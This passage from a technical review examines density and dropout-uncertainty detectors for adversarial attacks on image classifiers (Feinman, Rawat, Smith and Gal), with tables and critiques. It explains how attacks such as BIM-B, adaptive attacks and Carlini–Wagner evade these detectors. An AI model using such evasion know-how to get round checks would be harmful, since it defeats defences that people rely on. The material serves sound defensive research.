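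Where the image lands then determines how easy it is to detect. If it lands far from all training images of the wrongly predicted class, its distance from them should reveal the attack. If it lands close to them but also close to the decision boundary, distance is of little use, but the network's uncertainty should be high. Detection is hardest when the image lies close to the wrong class's training images and far from the boundary, for example in a pocket where the boundary bulges towards the other class. Neither distance nor uncertainty is then likely to reveal the attack.

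Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the hypothesis on synthetic images of letters, made by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating characters from 1,000 fonts. They had the program that drew the letters, so for each attacked image they could search for the closest image the program could produce. This was almost always the original image, which means the attack had moved it nearly perpendicular to the manifold. When they attacked the program's settings instead of the pixels, they also found misclassified letters that lay on the manifold, though these were much harder to find. The hypothesis therefore describes ordinary attacks well, but not every adversarial image.

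It also does not explain why attacks should differ from noise, since noise leaves the manifold too, as in Kindermans and Staats's curve experiment. Smith and Gal found a related problem, which is that some uncertainty measures do not separate attacks from harmless images that lie off the manifold, such as blends of two digits.

### The density and uncertainty scores

Feinman and colleagues measure distance in the network's last hidden layer, where they expect the classes to form simpler shapes. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of that layer for image $x$, and let $X_t$ be the training images of the predicted class $t$. The kernel density score is

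$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{h^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. An image at distance $h$ contributes 0.37, and one at distance $3h$ contributes 0.0001. The detector treats a low density as a sign of attack.

This score can separate attacks from noise even when both are equally far from the manifold in pixel space. Random noise mostly moves the image in directions the network is insensitive to, so it should change the hidden layer less than an attack does. The researchers tracked a few MNIST digits through the steps of BIM, the iterative gradient-sign attack. The density for the correct class fell as that for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the prediction changed.

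The uncertainty score is the variance of the network's outputs over 50 passes with dropout on. The researchers expected it to provide information that distance alone can't. They illustrate this with a one-dimensional Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that gives a prediction and an error band at every point. Two test points are equally far from their nearest training points, but the error band is much wider at one than at the other.

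### Attacks and controls

The researchers trained three convolutional networks, one each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers with the same dimensions as CIFAR-10 images. All three used a dropout rate of 0.5. The researchers excluded images that the network already misclassified, because an attacker has no reason to perturb them.

They ran BIM in two versions. BIM-A stops as soon as the label changes, so its images lie just beyond the decision boundary. BIM-B carries on for a fixed number of steps, well past the point where the label usually changes. In the researchers' published code, *detecting adversarial samples*, that number is 50. For FGSM and both versions of BIM, the table gives the $\sigma$ of Gaussian noise with the same mean L2 norm:

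| Dataset and attack | Mean L2 norm | Equivalent σ | σ in the code, before clipping | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 6.22 | 0.222 | 0.310 | 5.87% |
| MNIST, BIM-A | 2.62 | 0.094 | 0.128 | 0% |
| MNIST, BIM-B | 5.37 | 0.192 | 0.265 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 2.74 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 7.03% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM-A | 0.48 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.57% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM-B | 2.14 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.57% |
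| SVHN, FGSM | 7.08 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 3.29% |
| SVHN, BIM-A | 0.83 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0% |
| SVHN, BIM-B | 6.56 | 0.118 | 0.122 | 0% |

The two $\sigma$ columns differ most on MNIST, where clipping has the largest effect. The researchers drew stronger noise to compensate, so the noise and the attacks have the same mean length after clipping. Clipping also shortened the attacks. In the code, FGSM on MNIST uses $\varepsilon = 0.3$, which would give a norm of 8.4 if no pixel were clipped.

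Two further attacks were compared with random pixel flips instead of Gaussian noise. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels at a time, choosing those that most favour a particular wrong class. The other attack was a version of C&W, an optimisation attack named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, that also limits the number of changed pixels.

Noise reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 97.2% on MNIST, from 82.6% to 79.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 92.2% to 79.2% on SVHN. The paper gives only one accuracy figure for noisy images per dataset, although the noise level differed between attacks by a factor of up to nine. The attacks caused far more errors than the noise, making the networks misclassify at least 92% of images on every dataset.

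### Attacked images and their noisy twins

For each attacked image, the researchers checked whether its dropout variance was higher than that of the clean original, and whether it was higher than that of a noisy version of the same original. They report these comparisons for MNIST and CIFAR-10:

| Attack | MNIST: above clean original | MNIST: above noisy twin | CIFAR-10: above clean original | CIFAR-10: above noisy twin |
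|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 79.5% | 74.7% | 68.2% |
| BIM-A | 99.2% | 99.5% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| BIM-B | 60.7% | 35.6% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| JSMA (pixel flips) | 98.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| C&W (pixel flips) | 98.5% | 96.6% | 92.9% | 88.2% |

The FGSM results moderately support the idea that attacks raise uncertainty more than noise does. On CIFAR-10, nearly a third of the attacked images had no higher uncertainty than their noisy counterparts. On MNIST, 92.2% of the attacked images had higher uncertainty than their clean originals, and 79.5% had higher uncertainty than their noisy counterparts. The gap shows that noise of this size also raised uncertainty, so comparing attacked images only with clean ones would have overstated the score's performance.

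BIM-A gives the highest percentages of the three attacks with a Gaussian control, but on CIFAR-10 that control is weak. Noise with $\sigma = 0.009$ changes a typical pixel by about two of its 255 brightness levels. Noise this small barely changes the correct class's lead over the other classes, so the noisy image is practically a clean one, which is why the two CIFAR-10 percentages are almost identical. BIM-A images lie at the decision boundary by design, so dropout can easily move their predictions to either side. Any real photograph equally close to the boundary should be about as uncertain.

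The percentages also measure how often uncertainty was higher, not by how much. Each comparison is between two versions of the same image, so the percentages don't reflect how uncertainty varies from one clean image to another. A working detector has to apply one threshold to all images, so it can perform worse than these figures suggest.

Rawat and colleagues reported in the same year that uncertainty was similar under attack and under noise. Even in the experiment by Feinman and colleagues, the result depends on the attack, and uncertainty was lower under BIM-B than under matched noise.

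### The BIM-B reversal

On CIFAR-10, only 3.6% of BIM-B images produced higher network uncertainty than the noisy versions of the same images, and only 4.0% produced higher uncertainty than the unaltered originals.

BIM-B continues to raise the loss after the label has changed. Its perturbations on CIFAR-10 were about 4.5 times as long as those of BIM-A, which carried them deep into the wrong class's region. Dropout still changes the logits there, but it no longer changes the probabilities much. Suppose there are two classes, and dropout moves the lead of the predicted class up or down by 2:

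| Position of the image | Average lead | Lead in two passes | Probability in two passes | Variance per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the boundary | 0 | −2 and 2 | 0.119 and 0.881 | 0.145 |
| Clean image | 5 | 3 and 7 | 0.953 and 0.999 | 0.0005 |
| Far beyond the boundary | 10 | 8 and 12 | 0.9997 and 0.99999 | 0.00000003 |

Dropout has the same effect on the lead in every row. Variance rises as the attack approaches the boundary, then falls far below its starting value. Ma and colleagues give essentially this explanation. BIM-B could defeat the uncertainty score without any information about the detector, just by continuing to run.

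The reversal was weaker on MNIST, where BIM-B perturbations were only about twice as long as those of BIM-A. Most attacked images still had higher uncertainty than their clean originals, but only 35.6% had higher uncertainty than their copies with matched noise. That noise was strong enough to raise uncertainty on its own.

The density score still worked, and was lower for the attacked image than for the same image with matched noise in 86.7% of the MNIST cases and 99.1% of the CIFAR-10 cases. This is likely because the logits are linear functions of the last hidden layer. To keep raising the wrong class's logit above the others, BIM-B has to keep moving the activations in the direction that favours that class, and they can overshoot the region where its training images lie. The attacked image is then far from both the decision boundary and the training data.

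Such regions are not rare. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of one class varied in about 10 by the same measure. Because each search began from noise, the result mainly shows that there are regions of high confidence near almost any starting point. The network can therefore be confident about an image that is far off the manifold.

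That experiment used the probabilities of a single network, but dropout uncertainty also misses some inputs. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) maps dropout uncertainty on MNIST and finds "holes", places far from the training data where the sampled networks agree. Images from these holes look like garbage but receive high probabilities. An ensemble of several dropout networks had fewer holes. For text classifiers, *ADDMU* (2022) reports that earlier detectors performed poorly against "far-boundary" attacks, which likewise push an input well past the decision boundary, so it adds a measure of data uncertainty to the dropout variance.

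### The combined detector

Because the two scores fail in different situations, Feinman and colleagues combined them with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score from labelled examples. They pooled clean and noisy images as the negative class, and the overall ROC-AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN.

The combined detector's results varied widely around the average for all attacks. On CIFAR-10, it scored 72.2% against FGSM and 95.4% against BIM-B, the attack on which the uncertainty score had reversed. Results varied partly because the researchers built a separate detector for each attack. A detector fitted to BIM-B can learn that unusually low uncertainty is a sign of attack, while one fitted to FGSM learns that high uncertainty is. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell which detector to use.

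The retest by Ma and colleagues makes this clear, because it reports the two scores separately. They kept noisy images in the negative class and trained a logistic regression for each attack. The table compares their results with those of the original combined detector:

| Dataset and attack | Original combined detector | Retest: uncertainty only | Retest: density only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 90.6% | 32.4% | 78.1% |
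| MNIST, BIM-A | 97.2% | 91.6% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, BIM-B | 82.1% | 25.5% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 72.2% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM-A | 81.1% | 81.6% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM-B | 95.4% | 97.3% | 98.7% |

Uncertainty alone appears to detect BIM-B very well on CIFAR-10. But when Ma and colleagues trained the uncertainty detector on FGSM and tested it on BIM-B, its ROC-AUC was 2.65%. Reversing its scores would raise that to 97.35%, almost exactly the figure in the table, so the two detectors evidently used the same information in opposite directions. The density detector trained on FGSM still reached 89.7% against BIM-B.

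Two of the MNIST results for uncertainty are below chance, which is harder to explain because the detector was trained on the same attack it was tested on. When logistic regression uses a single score, the sign of its coefficient depends on which class has the higher average score. A few very uncertain images can dominate those averages, whereas ROC-AUC depends only on the ranking. This could produce a value below 50%, but the FGSM result still fits poorly with the original finding that 79.5% of attacked MNIST images were more uncertain than their noisy counterparts. Ma and colleagues used a different network, so the original result may not hold for MNIST networks in general.

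Pooling clean and noisy images obscures how well the detector distinguishes attacks from noise. The published code uses equal numbers of each, so the 72.2% for FGSM on CIFAR-10 could in principle combine 100% against clean images with 44% against noisy ones. The twin comparisons make such a large gap unlikely, but they don't give its size. The pooled overall figures also include the random pixel flips used for JSMA and C&W, so they don't measure performance against Gaussian noise alone.

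The experiment also did not separate attack detection from error detection. The researchers left out the images that the network misclassified without any attack, 17.4% of the CIFAR-10 test set, though these could have served as a second control.

### Later use of the two scores

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that evaded all ten detection methods they studied, including this one. Researchers have continued to use both scores despite this result. Smith and Gal's mutual-information detector, which other researchers retested in 2024, builds on the same hypothesis.

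*Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) proposes dropout uncertainty as a warning sign in a system that recognises landmines and other unexploded munitions. In one example, uncertainty was 0.222 for a clean image and rose from 0.278 to 0.555 as the attack's $\varepsilon$ increased from 0.001 to 0.05. Feinman and colleagues also found that most attacks raised uncertainty relative to clean images, but such a rise doesn't rule out a similar one from sensor noise.

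*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the density score to models trained on images and text together. For a version of CLIP, the score's ROC-AUC was between 98.7% and 100% on five datasets. But the negative class contained only clean images, so the result doesn't show whether the score would also flag matched noise. The researchers also tested adaptive attacks on a related score, the average distance to the ten nearest clean images. On a set of captioned photographs, attacks that changed only the image reduced this score's ROC-AUC from at least 96% to between 51% and 68% across four models.

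## Rawat and colleagues, 2017: similar uncertainty under attack and under noise

Later in 2017, Rawat and colleagues measured the uncertainty of four kinds of Bayesian network on attacked and noisy MNIST images. Uncertainty rose similarly in both cases, whereas Feinman and colleagues had found it higher under most attacks than under matched noise. Rawat and colleagues concluded that Bayesian networks could help detect attacks, since uncertainty was higher for attacked images than for clean ones. But if noise raises uncertainty just as much, a detector based on uncertainty will also flag noisy images.

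### Four Bayesian networks

Each method approximates the distribution over the network's weights in a different way. Bayes by Backprop gives every weight its own normal distribution and learns the means and variances by gradient descent. Probabilistic backpropagation also uses independent normal distributions, but updates them one training example at a time. At test time it passes means and variances from layer to layer, which yields a normal distribution over the logits. Variational matrix Gaussian uses one distribution for each layer's whole weight matrix. The rows and columns share variance parameters, so there are fewer to estimate. The fourth method is MC dropout.

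The first three networks were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. Each had two hidden layers, with 1,200 units per layer for Bayes by Backprop and 400 for the other two. Only the dropout network was convolutional, with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 500 units. Any difference between dropout and the other methods could therefore come from the architecture.

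Each prediction was the average of 100 samples, and the researchers applied FGSM to the loss of this average. If $p_y^{(t)}$ is the probability that sample $t$ gives the correct class, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x\big(-\log \bar p_y\big) = \frac{\sum_t p_y^{(t)}\,\nabla_x\big(-\log p_y^{(t)}\big)}{\sum_t p_y^{(t)}}$$

This is a weighted average of the sampled networks' gradients. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one that gives it 0.1, so the attack concentrates on the networks it has not yet fooled. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) recommends this version because a plain average of the gradients gives a weaker attack for the usual losses.

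### What happened as the perturbations grew

Accuracy fell quickly under FGSM, even when the changes were too small to see, but fell slowly under Gaussian noise until about $\sigma = 0.5$, where the distortion is obvious to a person. In both cases, predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio rose with the size of the perturbation. Uncertainty rose most sharply with probabilistic backpropagation, even for very small attacks and very weak noise.

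The two accuracy curves differ much more than the uncertainty curves do. Over a wide range of noise levels, the networks became less certain while still classifying most images correctly. A system that rejects images when the network is uncertain would therefore reject many noisy images that it would have classified correctly.

Rawat and colleagues interpret the rise in uncertainty as a response to distance from the training data. To compare the two kinds of perturbation on a common scale, they also measured how far the attacked and noisy images were from their nearest training images. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) gives a similar interpretation of the rise in uncertainty it reports on adversarial MNIST images. The comparison with noise makes this interpretation more plausible, since noisy images are also unlike the training data, and suggests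 that the rise has little to do with the attack itself.

### Plots of class probability against mutual information

The researchers plotted every image in a set as a point, with the probability of the predicted class on the horizontal axis and mutual information on the vertical axis. They call the resulting cloud an uncertainty footprint. Clean test images gather in the bottom right corner, where the class probability is high and the sampled networks agree. The footprints for FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and for Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ look alike, which is the paper's main evidence that the networks respond similarly to both.

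The footprints look alike partly because of the axes. When the class probability is near 1, predictive entropy must be low, and therefore so must mutual information. With ten classes, the upper limit for both is 0.54 nats at a class probability of 0.9 and 0.08 nats at 0.99, so every footprint narrows towards the same corner. The left side of the plot is more informative, because an image with a low class probability can have high or low mutual information.

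The researchers also gave the networks three kinds of pure noise, with no digit underneath:

- In the first set, every pixel came from a uniform distribution. Class probabilities were low and mutual information was high, as one would hope.
- In the second, pixels came from independent normal distributions with a mean and variance estimated from MNIST.
- In the third, all pixels came from one joint normal distribution with the means and covariances of MNIST, so neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in real digits.

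Probabilistic backpropagation gave highly confident predictions on the second and third sets, although tiny changes to real digits had made its predictions uncertain. The dropout network also gave high class probabilities on the third set. Rawat and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional architecture, because convolutional filters respond to local patterns and noise with the covariances of MNIST shares some of these patterns with real digits. The researchers add that differences in preprocessing may also have contributed.

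The approximation itself may also be at fault. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* compares dropout on MNIST with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but much more accurate way to sample a network's weights. Regions of misplaced confidence are more noticeable in the dropout network. Whatever the cause, uncertainty does not rise reliably with distance from the training data.

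### How strong the evidence for similarity is

The perturbations in the footprints are very large for MNIST. With $\varepsilon = \sigma = 0.5$, the adversarial perturbation and the Gaussian noise both have a nominal L2 norm of $0.5 \times 28 = 14$. MNIST pixels have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, so a typical digit is at an L2 distance of about 9.4 from a black image. The nominal perturbation is therefore larger than the one needed to erase the digit. An attacker allowed to change every pixel by up to 0.5 could turn all images into the same uniform grey.

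The two perturbations may also have had different lengths in practice. Rawat and colleagues state that they clipped the attacked images to the valid range, but don't say whether they clipped the noisy ones. In the experiment by Feinman and colleagues, FGSM perturbations on MNIST kept about 74% of their nominal length after clipping. If the attack kept the same share here, its length was about 10.4. The noise would then have been 35% longer than the attack if it was not clipped, and slightly shorter, at about 9.5, if it was.

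Longer noise could hide a real difference between the effects of attacks and noise on uncertainty. If noise had to be 35% longer than an attack to produce the same uncertainty, attacks would raise uncertainty more than noise of equal length, as Feinman and colleagues found for FGSM. Unclipped noise also makes about half the black pixels negative, which never happens in a real image, and this alone could make a network uncertain.

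The researchers made the attacked images in the footprints by running ordinary FGSM on a separately trained convolutional network, so that all four Bayesian networks received the same images. These attacks transferred easily, lowering accuracy and raising uncertainty. But a perturbation designed for another network follows the Bayesian network's own sensitive directions less closely, so it should behave somewhat more like noise. This can't fully explain why uncertainty was similar under attack and under noise, because the researchers reported very similar behaviour when they attacked each Bayesian network directly.

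Rawat and colleagues present all their evidence as plots and report no ROC-AUC for attacked against noisy images. Clouds of points can look alike even when a threshold would partly separate them. For example, if the uncertainty scores of two groups follow normal distributions with the same spread and means one standard deviation apart, the groups overlap heavily, but the ROC-AUC is 76%. That is higher than the 72.2% that Feinman and colleagues' combined detector achieved against FGSM on CIFAR-10.

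FGSM is also a weak attack, as Feng and colleagues note when discussing this experiment. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, its single step is so long that the gradient at the start may be a poor predictor of the network's behaviour at the end. The attack could then land in a region where the sampled networks disagree, much as large random noise does. PGD, which takes many small steps, can keep moving towards a confident wrong answer. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, Feng and colleagues found that FGSM did not push uncertainty below its level on clean images, whereas PGD fooled a detector based on uncertainty.

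### Reconciling the two results from 2017

The two experiments differ in several ways at once, and any of these differences could have contributed to the disagreement.

| Difference | Feinman and colleagues, MNIST | Rawat and colleagues | Evidence that it explains the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of perturbation | Mean L2 norm of 2.62 to 6.22 for FGSM and BIM | Nominal norm of 14 in the footprints | Inference from geometry |
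| Attack | Five attacks, one of which mostly lowered uncertainty relative to noise | FGSM only | Tested: results varied by attack on the same network |
| Model | Convolutional network with dropout | One convolutional network with dropout, three perceptrons with other methods | Partly tested, but without matched noise |
| Statistic | Attacked and noisy versions of the same image | Plots of whole groups of images | Inference from arithmetic |

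The choice of attack is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement. Feinman and colleagues used one network and one statistic per dataset, yet depending on the attack, uncertainty ranged from almost always higher than under noise to mostly lower. On MNIST, FGSM and BIM-B perturbations had similar lengths but gave opposite results, so size can't explain all of this variation. The clearest evidence of higher uncertainty came from attacks that stop at or near the decision boundary, and Rawat and colleagues ran no such attack. The disagreement is smaller for FGSM, the only attack both teams used, since about a fifth of Feinman and colleagues' attacked MNIST images had no higher uncertainty than their noisy counterparts.

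The size of the noise probably matters too. Small noise seldom brings an image near the decision boundary, but much larger noise can. The footprints use $\sigma = 0.5$, where accuracy under noise began to drop markedly, so many of the noisy images were probably near a boundary. Also, with ten classes, neither entropy nor mutual information can exceed $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats, so two groups that are both close to this limit can't differ much.

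Rawat and colleagues also tried smaller perturbations and described the uncertainties as behaving very similarly there too. But they give no figures for the gap between attack and noise at equal length, so one curve could stay well above the other even if both rise. A direct test would vary the length of FGSM perturbations and matched noise together on one network, and report the ROC-AUC between them at each length.

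Several experiments show that uncertainty under attack or under noise depends on the model, though they don't compare attacks with noise. In *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017), a dropout network attacked with FGSM on MNIST still gave its predicted class an average probability above 0.7. A network with a more flexible distribution over its weights lost nearly all its accuracy almost at once, but its uncertainty rose nearly to the maximum.

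*Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2025) compared how several methods respond to noise on a toy problem with two-dimensional points. Dropout's uncertainty hardly changed as the noise increased, but uncertainty rose clearly for ensembles and for Flipout, a more stable way to train Bayes by Backprop networks. The networks also received the noise level as a second input, so the result may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. Still, it suggests that whether there is a gap in uncertainty between attack and noise could depend on the method.

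Different statistics could give apparently contradictory results on the same data. Uncertainty varies a lot between clean images. In the landmine classifier, for example, two of four clean images had noticeably higher uncertainty than the others, although the network classified all four correctly. Suppose that the uncertainty of noisy images has a standard deviation of 1 on an arbitrary scale, and that attacking an image raises its uncertainty by 0.2 more than adding noise does, on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacked version then has higher uncertainty than the noisy version of the same image in 98% of cases. But a random attacked image has higher uncertainty than a random noisy one in only 56% of cases, and plots of the two groups would look almost the same.

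This can't explain everything either, because Feinman and colleagues also plotted the distribution of uncertainty for whole groups of MNIST images, and they describe the attacked images as statistically distinct from the noisy ones. But they show these plots only for BIM and JSMA, not for FGSM. With thousands of images, two groups can also be statistically distinct even when the difference between them is too small to be of much use to a detector.

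Two other differences are probably minor. Feinman and colleagues measured dropout variance, which closely follows mutual information, one of the measures that Rawat and colleagues used. Feinman and colleagues also left out images that the network had already misclassified, but these were only 1.3% of the MNIST test set.

### False alarms on noisy images

Rawat and colleagues did not work out what their result means for a detector that has to handle noisy images. If attacked and noisy images have the same distribution of uncertainty, any uncertainty threshold flags the same share of both. The ROC-AUC for telling them apart is then 0.5, however well uncertainty separates attacked images from clean ones.

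Suppose a system receives 10,000 images a day, of which 100 come from a noisy sensor and 10 are attacked. A threshold that catches 9 of the attacks will also flag about 90 of the noisy images, and perhaps some clean ones. Raising the threshold until it catches only 5 attacks still leaves about 50 false alarms from the noisy sensor. At either threshold, about one in eleven of the flagged perturbed images is an attack, the same share as among all perturbed images, so an alarm doesn't help distinguish an attack from noise.

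The score can still help detect unusual inputs, except for the kinds of pure noise on which some networks were confident. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich note that digital sensors are prone to noise and sometimes fail, and they want networks to report high uncertainty in such cases so that users can discard the prediction. For anyone looking for attackers, however, a rise in uncertainty under noise is a false alarm.

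Other kinds of detectors have produced such false alarms in practice. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built one that checks whether a network's layers are consistent with each other and whether its output is stable when the image changes slightly. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the detector flagged 35% of images with Gaussian noise and 79% of pixelated images, though none had been attacked.

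In another test, Yun and colleagues used only random noise that left the prediction unchanged. The detector flagged 4.5% of these images at a noise magnitude of 8/255, a common attack size on CIFAR-10, and 17.5% at 32/255. A detector can therefore raise few false alarms on noise of the same size as the attack and still raise many when a sensor produces more noise than that.

Yun and colleagues reduced the share of images with Gaussian noise that were flagged from 35% to 5.2% by using noisy images to choose a new threshold. This only works if attacked images score higher than noisy ones. If Rawat and colleagues are right that uncertainty is the same for both, a threshold that flags 5% of noisy images will catch only 5% of attacks of similar size.

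Unlike a noisy sensor, an attacker can also change tactics. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that small perturbations designed to change a Bayesian network's predictive entropy could shift it considerably, although it was harder to lower than to raise. Against such an attacker, a detector based on uncertainty could flag noisy images more often than attacked ones.

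In *LiBRe*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021) deliberately trained networks to respond to noise as if it were an attack, because they wanted a detector that did not depend on examples of particular attacks. They added uniform random noise to training images and trained the network to be uncertain about them. They chose this noise because it can, in principle, produce any perturbation within the size limit. But a random draw almost never points in an adversarial direction, so the method relies on the network extending its uncertainty from random directions to adversarial ones. Deng and colleagues report that the extra training greatly improved the detection of attacks. It should also make the detector flag harmless noise of the size used in training, because the network learned to be uncertain about such noise.

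## Smith and Gal's mutual-information detector and its retest in 2024

The 2017 experiments used different measures of uncertainty. In 2018, Smith and Gal argued that the choice matters and recommended mutual information over predictive entropy. On photographs of cats and dogs, mutual information was the only measure they tried that gave a useful detector. In 2024, Feng and colleagues found errors in the code behind that experiment. After they corrected the errors, detection was no better than chance.

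### The case for mutual information

Smith and Gal start from the off-manifold hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a detector needs a score that is high where the network lacks data and low everywhere else. Predictive entropy does not meet this requirement because it also rises on ambiguous images, whereas mutual information should stay low on them.

They checked this with two kinds of blend between MNIST digits. Averaging the pixels of two digits produces a faint double image that resembles nothing in the training data. For the other kind, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. Averaging the compressed versions of two digits and decoding the result gives a plausible digit between the two. Halfway between 3,000 pairs of digits from different classes, entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information rose only for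 the pixel blends and stayed low for the plausible digits.

A double image is unusual but not adversarial, so mutual information seems suited to finding unusual inputs. By the same reasoning, it should also rise on noisy images.

### Variance as an approximation

Smith and Gal derive the link between dropout variance and mutual information in a few steps. Written out class by class, mutual information is

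$$I = \sum_c \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_c^{(t)} \log p_c^{(t)} - \bar p_c \log \bar p_c\right)$$

For a probability $p$ near 1, $\log p$ is about $p - 1$. With this substitution, the linear terms cancel, because the average of $p_c^{(t)}$ over the passes is $\bar p_c$. What remains is

$$I \approx \sum_c \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(p_c^{(t)}\big)^2 - \bar p_c^{\,2}\right)$$

which is the variance summed over the classes.

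The approximation is poor for small probabilities. If two passes give one of two classes probabilities of 0.981 and 0.999, the summed variance is 0.00016, but the mutual information is 0.0050, about 31 times as large. This matters little to a detector if both measures rank images in nearly the same order, and they seem to. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between mutual information and the standard deviation across dropout passes was between 0.85 and 0.98, which means they agreed on which of two samples was more uncertain in roughly 92% to 99% of pairs. If that also holds for images, mutual information should have the same weakness as dropout variance, which fell when BIM kept running past the decision boundary.

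### The entropy bound

Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, because the expected entropy subtracted from it is never negative. With two classes, this limit is 0.325 nats when the average prediction is 90% confident, 0.056 at 99% and 0.008 at 99.9%. The score reaches the limit only if every pass is certain, for example if 99 passes give "cat" a probability of 1 and one pass gives "dog" a probability of 1. Ordinary disagreement between passes produces a much lower score. The passes of 0.981 and 0.999 also average 99%, but their mutual information is less than a tenth of the limit.

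With two classes, an attack that continues after the label has changed makes the network more confident, which lowers this limit. In the conference version of their paper, Smith and Gal add that attacks therefore implicitly search for images with low uncertainty, even when the attacker knows nothing about a detector. With ten classes, an attack could in principle remove all probability from the correct class and spread it evenly over the other nine, which gives an entropy of 2.20 nats. An attack that aims for one particular wrong class cannot spread the probability this way.

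Gaussian noise doesn't systematically push the network towards a confident answer. A strong attack could therefore score lower than noise of the same size, and a detector that flags high scores would then flag the noisy image and miss the attacked one. The bound alone doesn't establish that this happens. The bound is also low for confident clean images, and whether clean or attacked images score higher depends on how much the passes disagree within that bound.

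### Holes in dropout uncertainty

Smith and Gal used MNIST to map where a dropout network is uncertain. They trained an autoencoder that compresses each digit into two numbers, so every point on a flat map corresponds to an image. They decoded points into images, ran these through the network and shaded the map by uncertainty. Mutual information was low near the training data, including in the gaps between neighbouring classes, where entropy was high.

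Farther from the data, the network was confident about some nonsense images, and the maps had holes like those in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. Smith and Gal attribute this to dropout's approximation of the true distribution over the weights. That distribution probably has many separate peaks, each a different way to fit the training data, and dropout tends to describe only the area around one. Networks near the same peak can agree on the same mistake. An ensemble trained from different starting points helped here too, though Smith and Gal note that this need not bring the approximation closer to the true distribution.

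These maps contain only images the autoencoder can generate, so they leave out digits with a faint adversarial perturbation or with Gaussian noise on every pixel. The maps show that dropout can miss unusual inputs, but not whether attacks fall in the holes more often than noise does.

### The cats-and-dogs experiment

For a more realistic test, Smith and Gal took a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, and trained these to distinguish cats from dogs. They applied dropout only at the end, so all 20 passes at test time shared the same convolutional features. An attack that moved these features firmly towards the wrong animal could easily have made every pass predict that animal with confidence.

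The negative class contained clean images and images with Gaussian noise. The attacks were FGSM, BIM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which had recently won an attack competition. The table gives the ROC-AUC for each score, with $\varepsilon$ in brightness levels out of 255:

| Attack | Labels changed (dropout network) | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information | Mutual information, successful attacks only |
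|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 56.3% | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 0.497 |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 54.7% | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 0.491 |
| BIM, ε = 5 | 90.0% | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 0.733 |
| BIM, ε = 10 | 91.7% | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 | 0.723 |
| MIM, ε = 5 | 91.7% | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 0.669 |
| MIM, ε = 10 | 90.7% | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 | 0.665 |

Mutual information did best, but even its highest value was modest, and it was at chance against successful FGSM attacks. With dropout on, an image attacked with BIM had lower entropy than an image from the negative class in about 93% of comparisons. Smith and Gal conclude that the network was more confident about attacked images than about natural ones, and suggest that the dataset contains many ambiguous photographs. A detector that flagged unusually low entropy would have reached 0.93 against BIM and 0.95 against MIM, well above mutual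 information, but would have done little better than chance against FGSM.

In Smith and Gal's experiments, every attack changed more labels with dropout on than with it off, for example 90.0% against 75.7% for BIM with $\varepsilon = 5$. These results are evidence against their conclusion that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, though they did not present dropout as a convincing defence. The dropout network was less accurate on clean images, which may have made its labels easier to change.

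### Errors in the code

Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found three problems. One involved batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales a network's activations. During training, this layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images, but at test time it should use fixed values. The code left it in training mode and processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches. An image's score could therefore depend on the other images in its batch, which would help a detector in the experiment but not in practice.

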